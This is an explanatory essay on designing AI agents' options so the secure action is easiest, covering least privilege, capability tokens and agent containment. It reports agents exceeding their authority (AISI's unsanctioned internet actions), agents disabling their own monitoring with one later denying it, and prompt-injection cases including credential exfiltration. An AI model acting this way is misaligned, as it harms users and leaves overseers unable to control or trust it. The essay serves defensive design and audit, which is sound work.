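# Designing an agent's options so that the secure action is the easiest one

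## What it means for the secure option to be the easiest

In computer security, designing for the path of least resistance means arranging a system so that the easiest way to do a job is also a secure way to do it. For example, a programmer may need a script to read from a company database that requires a password. The quickest solution is to paste the password into the script, which takes a few seconds and works the first time. The secure solution is to keep the password in a vault, a separate program that releases credentials only to approved software, but this can mean filing a request, installing a library and finding out why the first connection fails. Both scripts work, but anyone who obtains a copy of the one containing the password can open the database. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys,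 on the public part of the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025.

A company that wants to keep passwords out of its code can forbid them. It can also have its servers give every approved script a temporary credential at start-up, so that pasting in a password is extra work with no benefit. More generally, the easiest, quickest and best-rewarded way to finish a task should leave the system secure.

Security engineers developed this idea with people in mind, but it now matters for AI agents too. These agents are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that run commands, edit files and call other software to carry out a task. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studies real sessions with coding agents, reports that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases. "Vibe-coded" changes, in which the person leaves the writing to the agent, introduced detectable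 vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes that people wrote alone. The people and tasks in the two groups may differ, so the agents may not account for the whole gap.

### Where the principle comes from

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design rules for shared computers, two of which form part of the principle. One is fail-safe defaults, which means that the system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it. They traced this rule to a suggestion made in 1965 and defended it by comparing the effects of design mistakes. In a system that works by granting permission, a mistake tends to lock out someone who should get in, and that person soon complains, whereas in a system that works by listing who may not enter, a mistake lets in someone who should stay out and may go unnoticed in normal use.

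The other is least privilege, the rule that a program or user gets only the access the task needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the access.

Neither least privilege nor fail-safe defaults addresses effort. Saltzer and Schroeder covered that in a separate rule, "psychological acceptability", which calls for an interface so easy to use that people apply the protection routinely and automatically. When Smith (2012) revisited the list, he found that almost all of the dozen textbooks he reviewed recognised least privilege, and that fail-safe defaults survived as "deny by default". He placed psychological acceptability among the rules with no central role in current practice. As an example, he noted that many people still do not follow decades-old advice about choosing and guarding passwords.

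Ka-Ping Yee, a user interface researcher, published a guideline linking effort to access in 2002 and restated it in 2005: match the most comfortable way of doing a task with the least granting of authority. Authority is broader than permission, which is the access recorded in a security mechanism's settings. Authority covers everything an agent can actually bring about, directly or through other programs. A mail program without permission to delete files still has the authority to do so if it can have a file manager delete them.

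Yee's guideline involves ranking the ways of doing a task both by the effort they take and by the authority they grant. Least privilege concerns only authority, but Yee asked the designer to make one option lowest on both. For example, a photo-editing app might need one picture. If sharing that picture takes six taps and sharing the whole library takes one, a careful user can still share only the picture, but sharing the library is easier.

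Yee supported his guidelines with reasoning and examples from real software. He admitted that they were not experimentally proven, so they are best read as a designer's rules of thumb. He also wrote questions for auditing a system against them.

### A simple model of the choice

An agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, an ordinary program or a language model with tools. Its *option space* is the set of actions open to it in a given situation, along with the payoff and resistance of each. The programmer with the script, for example, can paste in the password, use the vault or give up. *Payoff* is what an action is worth to the agent by whatever standard its training or instructions set. *Resistance* is everything that makes the agent less likely to take an action: extra steps, delay, risk of failure, lost reward, or difficulty discovering that the action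 exists. A system is in a *secure state* when its stated security policy holds. If the policy is that no password exists outside the vault, the system leaves the secure state when the programmer saves the script with the password in it.

A simple model ties these terms together. For each action, let *p* be the chance of success as the agent estimates it, *V* the value of success to the agent, and *c* the cost of trying. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

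*p* × *V* − *c*.

Suppose a working script is worth 10 points to the programmer. Pasting the password works with probability 0.98 and takes 1 point of effort, so it scores 0.98 × 10 − 1 = 8.8. Using the vault works with probability 0.8, since the set-up may go wrong, and takes 4 points of effort, so it scores 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4.0. The programmer pastes the password because it scores higher.

That sum leaves out the risk of a leak. Suppose that a pasted password has a 1% chance of causing the company a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, an expected loss of 10. For the company, pasting is then worth 8.8 − 10 = −1.2, while the vault is still worth 4.0. The programmer and the company therefore rank the two options in opposite orders, though neither has made a mistake. Much the same gap exists for coding agents. According to *PRECEPT* (2026), the methods these agents use to learn from experience aim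 at finishing tasks or at efficiency, and insecure code that works still passes its functional tests. The agent therefore loses nothing by writing insecure code.

This model is useful even if neither a programmer nor a language model does the arithmetic, but it leaves things out. It treats each choice as a single step and compares only the options the agent has thought of. The estimate *p* can also be wrong. An article on usable security in the software magazine Increment distinguishes the path of least resistance from the path of *perceived* least resistance. People who learn that dismissing ten warnings in a row gets the job done will dismiss all ten.

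### What a designer can change

The designer can shape the agent's options in four ways: by removing an option, adding one, changing how difficult or rewarding one is, or choosing what happens when the agent does nothing.

Removing the insecure option is the bluntest method. If the database stops accepting long-lived passwords, a pasted one opens nothing and scores 0 × 10 − 1 = −1, so the vault has the highest score, still 4.0. The next-best option is giving up, which scores 0, and the vault would score higher than that until the effort of using it reached 8. This assumes that the list of options is complete, but a programmer who finds the vault too troublesome might copy the whole database to a laptop, an option nobody had considered.

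Adding an option can work without forbidding anything. A temporary credential that arrives automatically, with a 0.98 chance of success and a penalty of 0.5, scores 9.3 and beats pasting, which scores 8.8. Google has combined addition with removal on a large scale by building protections into the libraries, frameworks and deployment tools its programmers use. For instance, a database library can refuse any command that contains raw text typed by a visitor and offer a safe way to pass that text along. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that the approach drastically reduced common classes of defect, in some cases to near zero, across hundreds of applications and thousands of developers. This is Google's account of its own practice, not a controlled trial, but it is evidence on a scale that Yee's guidelines lacked.

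A change in incentives alters the choice only if it is large enough. Suppose that a scanner searches new code for passwords and rejects what it catches. If it catches 40% of them, the chance that pasting succeeds falls to 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588, and pasting scores 4.9, still ahead of the vault. If it catches 60%, pasting scores 2.9 and the programmer switches to the vault. The switch happens at about 49%. Below that, the scanner stops some leaks, but the programmer still pastes. A designer who trains an AI agent can also lower *V* by deducting marks for insecure code that passes its tests.

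The last lever is inaction, which Increment calls the "zero-order path". Doing nothing takes no effort, so whatever results from it has an advantage over the alternatives. If every new script comes with the temporary credential already set up, a programmer who changes nothing has a secure script. The rule of fail-safe defaults uses this lever too, since an agent that does nothing gets no access. But an agent that needs access to finish its work will soon act, and then the outcome depends on which way of getting access is easiest.

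### Resistance for an agent that does not tire

Much of the resistance in these examples comes from tedium, delay and paperwork, which deter people. Saltzer and Schroeder had already shown that such obstacles affect machines differently. The 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords might be enough to stop a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second goes through them all in under half a second. The effort needed to get round a protection is called its "work factor". Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that designers could often calculate it, because most successful attacks exploit a programming error or hardware fault that takes an unknown time to find. Smith found that the profession had since embraced the idea anyway.

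An AI agent is limited by the number of steps it may take, the amount of text it can keep in view, the reward it learned to seek, and which options come up in its reasoning. A tenth confirmation box that would exhaust a person's patience is a weak obstacle to an agent, because it does not get bored and trying again usually takes only one more step.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) shows several of these limits in a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six can finish the task, but three have much more authority than it needs. One task is to change the name of an employee's manager. The ordinary tools do this through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the database. The agent has five turns, and the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error.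 In more than 30% of tasks, six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool while an ordinary one was still untried. GPT-5.2, one of the more careful models, did so 5 times before any failure, 13 times after one tool had failed and 35 times after two had.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with eight models, and also ran a version without errors with three small ones. One of these, Qwen3-8B, used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks when nothing failed, and turned to one prematurely in 56.6% when there were errors. In terms of the choice model, a failed call seems to lower the agent's estimate of *p* for ordinary tools, although a second call to the same tool always succeeds in this benchmark and takes one turn. This is an inference, since the researchers recorded choices and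 not estimates.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, tried each ordinary tool once in most tasks, met three errors, and then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately not used the powerful tools. It finished 19.9% of the tasks. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the standard prompt with one that advised using least privilege and retrying at the same privilege level, it finished 32.0%. Retrying had been available and secure from the beginning and took little effort, but an option is not easy for an agent that does not consider it.

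The text in the agent's context has a similar effect. In *PRECEPT*'s experiments, agents that had fixed a vulnerability repeated it on a variant of the same task 36.7% of the time, but only 13.9% of the time when the earlier fix stayed in view. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that every leading agent it tested copied insecure patterns from the surrounding code, and that asking agents to follow the project's conventions made this worse. When the same agents reviewed the results, they identified the vulnerabilities they had introduced in 69.9% of reviews on average. They mostly had the knowledge to avoid these vulnerabilities, but following the existing code was easier.

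### Invariants and tendencies

A designer who shapes an agent's options may want either of two easily confused results. An *invariant* holds when no sequence of possible actions leads from the starting state to an insecure one. A *tendency* makes the agent less likely to enter insecure states but leaves them reachable.

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave the idea of an invariant a mathematical form for military computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy. In their model, a state of the system includes a list of which programs currently have access to which files. Each program has a clearance and each file a classification, and both carry "need-to-know" categories, such as project numbers. A state is secure if, for every program *S* with access to a file *O*,

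clearance(*S*) ≥ classification(*O*), and categories(*S*) ⊇ categories(*O*),

so that the program is cleared to the file's level and holds every category attached to it. Now suppose that the rules for moving from one state to the next never change these labels, and never add an access that breaks the condition. Then a system that starts in a secure state stays secure forever. The proof is by induction. If the state at one step is secure, the accesses that carry over to the next step still meet the condition, because the labels are the same, and any new accesses meet it by assumption. The next state is therefore secure too, and so on without end. Bell and LaPadula wanted certainty and no percentages; they wrote that they must "insist on absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy".

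The certainty depends on how "secure" is defined. McLean showed this in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) by reversing a condition in a later version of Bell and LaPadula's model. The original condition stopped ordinary programs from reading secret files while writing to less secret ones. McLean's reversed condition let them copy secrets into unclassified files, and he proved the same theorem for it by the same kind of induction. He concluded that one can learn almost nothing about security from the theorem. The hard questions are whether the definition captures what people mean by "secure" and whether a real system meets it.

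It also depends on rules that nobody can alter or bypass, as Bell and LaPadula pointed out. AI agents have broken this condition in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph that could edit its own configuration file, including any limits the file contained. An attacker could use that ability to make Amp run arbitrary commands.

When a design only makes the secure action more likely, the designer can at most report how often the agent takes it under particular conditions. Parkinson and colleagues added a note to each tool's description stating how much privilege the tool carried, and instructed the model to prefer the least. Nothing forced the model to follow the notes or the instruction. In Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, premature use of a powerful tool fell from 38.4% of tasks to 2.9%. But the model still used such a tool at some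 point in 39.3% of tasks, down from 77.2%, because it often tried all the ordinary tools once and then turned to a powerful one. GPT-5.2 did best on premature use, with none in 544 tasks.

Even zero observed lapses is weak evidence that an agent never lapses. With none in 544 tasks, the usual 95% interval still includes a true rate of about 0.7%. If tasks were independent, an agent with that rate would have about an even chance of at least one lapse in a hundred tasks, since 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, so a rate measured on ordinary work puts no limit on the rate under attack. For example, the coding agent Devin had a tool for opening network ports, meant for testing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how someone abused it through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent would read.

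Of the four levers, only removing an option, or refusing it by default in a way the agent cannot override, can secure an invariant by itself. New options, costs and rewards only make secure actions more likely. They are still needed, because an invariant can hold in a system that nobody can use. Bell and LaPadula noted that rules under which users never get any information could satisfy their theorem. A usable system has to leave some actions open, and the agent still chooses among them. For example, an agent may have legitimate access to a tool that edits a single record and another that edits the whole database. It breaks no access rule if it uses the second to correct a name.

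## Listing the agent's options and finding its easiest route

A designer who wants an agent to pick the narrower of two permitted tools first has to know what its options are and which one it finds easiest. Yee's audit questions turn this into a procedure. He wrote them for software that people operate, but they apply to AI agents with little change:

1. What are the typical tasks?
2. What is the easiest route to completing each one?
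3. How much authority does that route use?
4. What would make the safest route easier, or the easiest route safer?

The easiest route is the option with the highest *p* × *V* − *c* in the choice model, counting costs to the agent rather than to a person.

Suppose a maintenance agent looks after a company's test database, where programmers try out changes before customers see them. The disk is nearly full, and the agent must free some space. The job doesn't involve the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. Finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

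### Writing down the routes

Each entry in the task list should state the result the company wants and leave the method open. For example, an entry could be "Free space on the test database's disk" but not "Delete old files with the limited token", because the second assumes the route the auditor is trying to find.

The agent has at least three options. It could use an administrator token that an engineer left on the machine after an earlier repair. (An access token is a credential that lets its holder use a particular resource in a particular way.) The administrator token gives access to both the test database and production. The agent could also request a token limited to the test database, which means filling in a form and waiting. Or it could ask a person to free the space.

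| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Score | What the agent can reach with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the administrator token | 0.95 | 2 | 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 | Test database and production |
| Request a limited token | 0.95 | 6 | 0.95 × 10 − 6 = 3.5 | Test database only |
| Ask a person | 0.9 | 7 | 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 2.0 | Nothing new |

Giving up scores 0. The agent therefore takes the administrator token, although it doesn't need access to production. Both tokens are equally likely to finish the job, so the 4-point gap between them comes entirely from the form and the wait.

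The auditor should also check that the narrower route can do the job. If the limited token does not let the agent delete the files that fill the disk, using the administrator token may be a reasonable response to a badly designed system. To rule this out in their benchmark, Yang and colleagues kept a tool only if two language models both judged it sufficient for the task. Two people with experience in AI safety then reviewed each scenario.

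With that settled, they could define an over-privileged choice exactly. Write priv(*t*) for the privilege level of a tool *t*. Choosing *t* is over-privileged if there is another tool *t*′ that is sufficient for the task, that the agent has not yet ruled out, and for which

priv(*t*′) < priv(*t*).

The administrator token fits this definition if the limited token works and the agent has not tried it. A company auditing its own system can test whether the limited token works by running the job with it and seeing whether the disk empties, rather than relying on someone's judgement of a description.

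### Counting authority as well as permissions

An agent may be able to reach more than its permissions show, so reading them is the quickest check but can miss important routes. In Yee's example, a computer's settings allow only Alice to read a file that belongs to her. If she runs a web server that has her access and publishes the file, anyone who can connect to the server can read it too. Visitors then have the authority to obtain the file's contents without having permission to open the file itself.

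The maintenance agent could be in a similar position. Suppose the company deletes the administrator token, leaving the agent with permission to use the test database and write to a shared folder. A scheduling program runs every script in that folder with administrator rights. The agent has no direct permission to change production, but it can still do so by putting a script in the folder.

To find routes like this, the auditor can list everything the agent can change or contact directly, then add whatever the programs and people on the list could do in response, repeating this until nothing new appears. For the maintenance agent, the list starts with the test database and the folder. The first round adds the scheduler's rights, which give access to production. The final list may include things the agent can't reach, because some programs check requests and refuse them. It will also be incomplete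 if the auditor has overlooked a connection.

Authority also varies in kind. Yang and colleagues distinguish five ways in which a tool can exceed what a task needs:

- it requires higher rights, such as an administrator's;
- it affects more people or systems than the task concerns;
- it makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do;
- it skips a check or an approval;
- it exposes more data than necessary.

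A tool that edits one record without the usual approval is narrow in scope but still excessive. The agents in the benchmark were not equally prone to all five kinds of excess. Qwen3.5-397B chose a powerful tool prematurely in 45.7% of tasks where the tool skipped a safeguard, 42.4% where it had higher rights, and 13.1% where it reached more people or systems. An auditor with little time might therefore start with tools that skip checks or approvals.

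A tool's description is an imperfect guide to its authority. Parkinson and colleagues had a language model sort 3,264 tools into "read", "write" and "administer" from their names and descriptions, and one of the researchers checked a sample. An outside rater then classified 150 of the tools and agreed with 82% of the labels. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the rater chose "administer" where the label was "write". If the rater was right, the labels tended to understate what the tools could do.

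### Changing the ranking

The company can make the safest route easier by issuing the limited token at the start of every job. The agent then no longer has to fill in a form or wait, so the effort falls from 6 to 1 and the route scores 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, compared with 7.5 for the administrator token.

If a shorter form reduced the effort only to 3, the limited token would score 6.5, still lower than the token already on the machine. Both tokens have the same chance of success, so the limited one scores higher only if its effort drops below 2, the effort of using the other token.

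The company can also make the easiest route safer by replacing the token on the machine, which opens production, with one that opens only the test database. The agent then does what it did before, for the same score of 7.5. This change does not depend on the auditor's estimates, but other programs may rely on the old token, and someone has to find them before they stop working.

### A secure route must also work

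Now suppose that the company issues limited tokens automatically, but they often expire halfway through a job, so the route succeeds only 60% of the time. Its score falls to 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, and the agent goes back to the administrator token. The limited token needs an 85% success rate to match the administrator token's score, since 0.85 × 10 − 1 = 7.5. Below that rate, the administrator token is still the easier route, even though limited tokens take little effort to get.

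This treats the choice as a single step. An agent that can try one token after the other does better by starting with the limited one and keeping the administrator token in reserve. It pays 1, succeeds 60% of the time, and otherwise falls back on a route worth 7.5:

0.6 × 10 − 1 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 8.0.

The reverse order scores 7.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 7.75. An agent that follows the better order starts every job with the limited token and falls back on the administrator token in 40% of them. An auditor who looked only at first choices would find nothing wrong. Even if the limited token succeeded 95% of the time, the agent would use the administrator token in one job out of twenty as long as that token remained on the machine.

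Parkinson and colleagues saw this delay in Qwen3.5-397B. It was largest when they gave the model the privilege labels without telling it to prefer the least privilege. Premature use of powerful tools then fell by 19.3 percentage points, but use of them after trying every ordinary tool rose by 15.1 points, so most of the apparent gain came from the model using powerful tools later.

In a task to publish an article, the labels alone led the model to try all three ordinary tools before it used a powerful one. When the researchers added the instruction, the model called the first ordinary tool again and succeeded.

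The agent's decision to retry depends on how far the failure lowers its estimate of *p*. If the maintenance agent treats an error as a temporary fault, it still gives a second attempt with the limited token a 95% chance of success, for a score of 8.5. If it concludes that the token works only 60% of the time, a second attempt scores 5 and the administrator token looks better.

Models also react differently to the same obstacle. Unlike Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B was no more likely to use a powerful tool when other tools failed. But in 96 of the 544 tasks, it called a tool that did not exist after its first error. A company that replaces one model with another should therefore repeat the audit, even if nothing else has changed.

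Changes to the tool descriptions are another reason to repeat the listing. As a control, Parkinson and colleagues added each tool's typical response time to its description, which has nothing to do with privilege. DeepSeek-v3.2's premature use of powerful tools rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. Much of this increase may have come from the model calling tools more often in general, since it also ended far fewer tasks without calling any. Even so, a company that made this harmless-looking edit would see its agent use excessive authority more often.

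### When agents could do more than they were meant to

In July 2026, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went well beyond their assigned task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which an agent had to break into a simulated network, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran this exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

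AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. No agent therefore had to escape from its sandbox, the enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach. OpenAI (2026) explains that AISI meant to authorise attacks only inside the simulated network. The prompt identified that network and listed several systems as out of bounds, but it did not specify which uses of the open internet were allowed.

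Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an "authority failure": the agent uses capabilities it already has to go beyond its task. In a "containment failure", the agent defeats the controls around it. Stronger controls help against containment failures but would have made little difference here, because the internet connection was part of the design. An audit of authority would have listed that connection as "can contact people and services outside the exercise", however modest its purpose.

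The intended route was also less attractive than AISI had planned. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. In the choice model, this belief brings *p* close to zero for every permitted route, so the agent will prefer any other route that seems worth taking. The mistake does not fully explain the results, because AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. OpenAI likewise notes that the two actions by its model were not necessary to complete the task.

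The incident does not give a reliable estimate of how often agents would take such actions in other settings. AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent. AISI was also still unsure how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

A second case in OpenAI's account shows why an auditor should test the environment itself. Irregular, a security testing company, told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The exercise's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. An auditor who relied on the instructions would have left internet access off the list of the agent's options.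 Trying to open a web page from the test machine would have revealed the mistake.

An agent may also be able to change the safeguards meant to control it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which agents considered whether to preserve safety monitoring and then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One of the agents later denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but did not yet have a satisfying explanation. For an audit, the cause matters less than both agents' ability to weaken the monitoring. The list of what an agent can change should therefore include monitoring and alerts, even if none of its tasks involves them.

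### What an audit misses

An audit's main weakness is that it lists only the routes someone thought of. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulation of a small company's network. The designers did not intentionally include a way in, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, so a list of workable routes that was complete for the older model would have been incomplete for the newer ones. These agents were told to find a way in, and their safeguards were off, so the result does not show how often an ordinary maintenance agent would look for one.

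New routes can also appear after the audit. During the July incident, one agent left behind accounts and other material that agents in later runs found and used. When several agents share a machine, a folder or a website, the auditor has to consider what each might leave behind that the others could use.

An audit that starts from typical tasks may also miss rare ones. The company's limited token works well on a normal day. But if the disk fills up one night and the service that issues tokens goes down with it, the limited token has no chance of success, and the best remaining route is the administrator token, at 7.5. An audit should include a few such failures, especially ones that break something the secure route depends on.

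The scores are uncertain as well. In the example, the limited token scores 8.5 and the administrator token scores 7.5. If the deduction for using the limited token should be 2.5 points instead of 1, its score falls to 7.0 and the agent chooses the administrator token. A designer who cannot measure these quantities should aim for a wide margin and test what the agent does before relying on the ranking.

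AISI responded to its own incident partly by improving the intended route and partly by limiting what agents could do if they left it. It said it was adding checks that each task can be solved the way its designers intend, and that it would require a justification each time it allowed internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed its test designs. By October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

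Limits on authority are useful because they also apply to routes missing from the list. Suppose the maintenance agent's machine holds no credential for production, and no program the agent can reach will act on production for it. The agent may still find an unexpected way to free disk space and ruin the test database in the process, but it will not damage production.

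## Removing authority the task does not need

Deleting one forgotten credential narrows an agent's authority, but the agent will soon have too much again if the system gives every program broad access by default. A lasting fix has to change how programs get access.

### Access lists and tokens

Most operating systems protect each file with an access list of the user accounts that may read or change it. When a program tries to open a file by name, the system checks whether the account the program is running under is on that list. Suppose Dana starts a coding agent on her laptop and asks it to correct one spreadsheet. The agent runs under Dana's account, so it can open the spreadsheet, but also her tax returns, her saved passwords and every other file whose list includes her account.

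The agent gets all this by running as Dana, without selecting a credential for any of it. Security researchers call this *ambient authority*. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a world where doors have no keys and simply open for the right person.

The alternative is a *capability*, a token that both names a resource and grants access to it. If Dana's agent had only a token for the spreadsheet, it could edit the spreadsheet but could not request the tax returns. Guessing their file name would not help, because a name alone does not grant access in such a system.

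In principle, access lists and tokens can record the same facts. Consider a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where each cell shows what that program may do with that file. An access list stores one column, and a program's tokens store one row. Miller and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading because it leaves out how access changes as programs start and stop. An access list has to name everyone who may use the file, so in practice administrators list long-lived accounts rather than individual runs of a program. If Dana starts one agent to fix the spreadsheet and another to book a flight, the list treats both as Dana, whereas each run can have its own tokens.

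A company can cut off an agent's access after giving it a token, though people often object that this is impossible. Miller and colleagues describe a method that dates from 1974. Instead of a token for a database, the company gives the agent a token for a relay that passes requests on to the database. The company keeps control of the relay and turns it off when the job ends. The agent still has its token, but that token and any copies the agent gave to other programs no longer work.

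Many tokens that AI agents use today fall short of this design because they are strings of text, so any program that reads one can copy it and send it anywhere. In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, a program can pass a token only to a program it already has access to. White (2025) adds that no existing capability system can operate at the scale of cloud computing. A company that uses text tokens therefore has to limit what each token gives access to and keep other programs from reading it.

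### The confused deputy

Access lists cause a particular kind of accident when one program works for two parties. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used. The engineers let it write to any file in its own directory so that it could save these statistics, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file even though the customer did not, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

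Hardy explains why checking file names would not fix the problem. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse every file in its own directory either, because some people had legitimate access to files there. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare then added a command that let programs state whose authority they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

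The problem arose because the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer and could not keep the two apart. With tokens, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a token for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

An AI agent that reads email is in a similar position, because it has its user's access to the mailbox and reads messages from strangers. If a stranger sends an instruction to forward a contract, the agent may use the user's authority to comply. Tokens are a weaker remedy here than they were for the compiler. A programmer could write into the compiler which token went with which output, whereas a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as text in one context and has to work out what to do. It may then use a legitimate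 mailbox token on the stranger's behalf. Narrow tokens limit the damage from this kind of confusion but don't prevent it.

### Granting access by choosing

Narrow access is easier to adopt if it takes no extra work to set up. In what Yee calls *security by designation*, a person gives a program access to something by picking it for the program to work on. In the photo-editing example, the user has to pick a picture anyway. If the phone's own picture chooser gives the app only that picture, the user has no separate permission to set.

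In the choice model, suppose an edited picture is worth 10 to the user, the edit works 95% of the time, and the effort of picking the picture counts as 1. If the app already has access to the whole library, the score is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. Restricting the app through a settings screen might add another 2 in effort, lowering the score to 6.5. With access by designation, the app gets only the picture the user picks, with no extra step, so the score is still 8.5.

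For an AI agent, the equivalent is a folder that a person mounts, or makes visible inside the agent's sandbox. Dana has to tell the agent which project to work on, and choosing the folder does that and limits the agent's access to it. A token that works for one session has a similar effect if the system issues it when the session starts.

However, Dana can mount her entire home folder about as quickly as one project, which gives the agent access to nearly everything again. A link inside the mounted folder may also lead to a file outside it, so the software has to follow each link to its destination before deciding whether to allow access.

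Sometimes the request itself specifies what the agent needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking an agent to open issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track problems, and comment that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs nothing else on the site or in the user's browser. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read the discussion but no longer needs to write in the comment box.

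That change is hard to automate safely. A system could clear the agent's context and work out permissions from the new request, but then the agent loses what it has learned. If the system keeps the context, any text that a stranger wrote in the issue could influence which permissions the agent gets next. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, existing tools that translate ordinary language into formal access rules typically use a language model and do not validate the result. Mounting a folder avoids this difficulty because a person chooses the folder and ordinary software applies the choice.

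### Three ways to contain an agent

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three designs, each for a different group of users. Claude.ai runs code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, works in a sandbox on the user's own computer and asks for approval when it needs to act outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, a tool for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

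| Design | What the agent can reach | Main cost | Who has to exercise judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container | A temporary file system on Anthropic's servers | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's files | Anthropic, in advance |
| Local sandbox with approvals | Files on the user's computer, with changes only in the project folder; no network by default | Interruptions when the agent needs an exception | The user, who has to understand commands |
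| Virtual machine | Folders the user mounts, approved network addresses and any connectors the user adds | Starting a whole virtual machine | The user when choosing folders, and company administrators |

The container removes the most authority, but an agent inside it cannot repair a program directly on someone's laptop. Claude Code can, and its design relies on programmers being able to read a command and see what it would do. Their attention is a weak point, since users approved about 93% of requests. The sandbox is also weakened because a program outside it decides whether its limits apply to each command. A careless approval or persuasive planted text can therefore let a command run without those limits.

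Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask office workers to judge commands that delete files, so it gave Cowork a boundary that does not depend on their approval. Passwords and keys stay in the host computer's credential store, and the agent's virtual machine gets a limited token for the session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own token. Users can mount a folder as read-only, or allow changes but no deletions. The agent can still damage any file it is allowed to change in a mounted folder.

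This design had drawbacks that Anthropic discovered only in use. In the first version, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine so that no outside program could grant an exception. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside and left code execution inside, a change it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved out the connectors that link Cowork to other software on the computer, so their safety now depends on which ones administrators and users install. The isolation that confines the agent also blocks the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can collect logs afterwards but cannot monitor the virtual machine live.

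A boundary also has to be in place before the agent's software reads anything. Claude Code used to load a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. Those settings could include commands, so someone could plant commands in a shared project and have them run on the computer of anyone who opened it. Anthropic fixed this and similar flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

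### An attack delivered by the user

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested what happens when malicious instructions come from the user. In a controlled exercise, the researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt described routine work, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

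Claude models usually resist planted instructions much better than this. On one benchmark, Anthropic reports that such attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in about 5–6% of cases when an attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Many defences compare the agent's actions with what its user wants. Here the user had pasted in the instruction, so there was no mismatch to detect. The 24 successes all came from one prompt, so we can infer little about how often other prompts would work, though an attacker needs only one that does.

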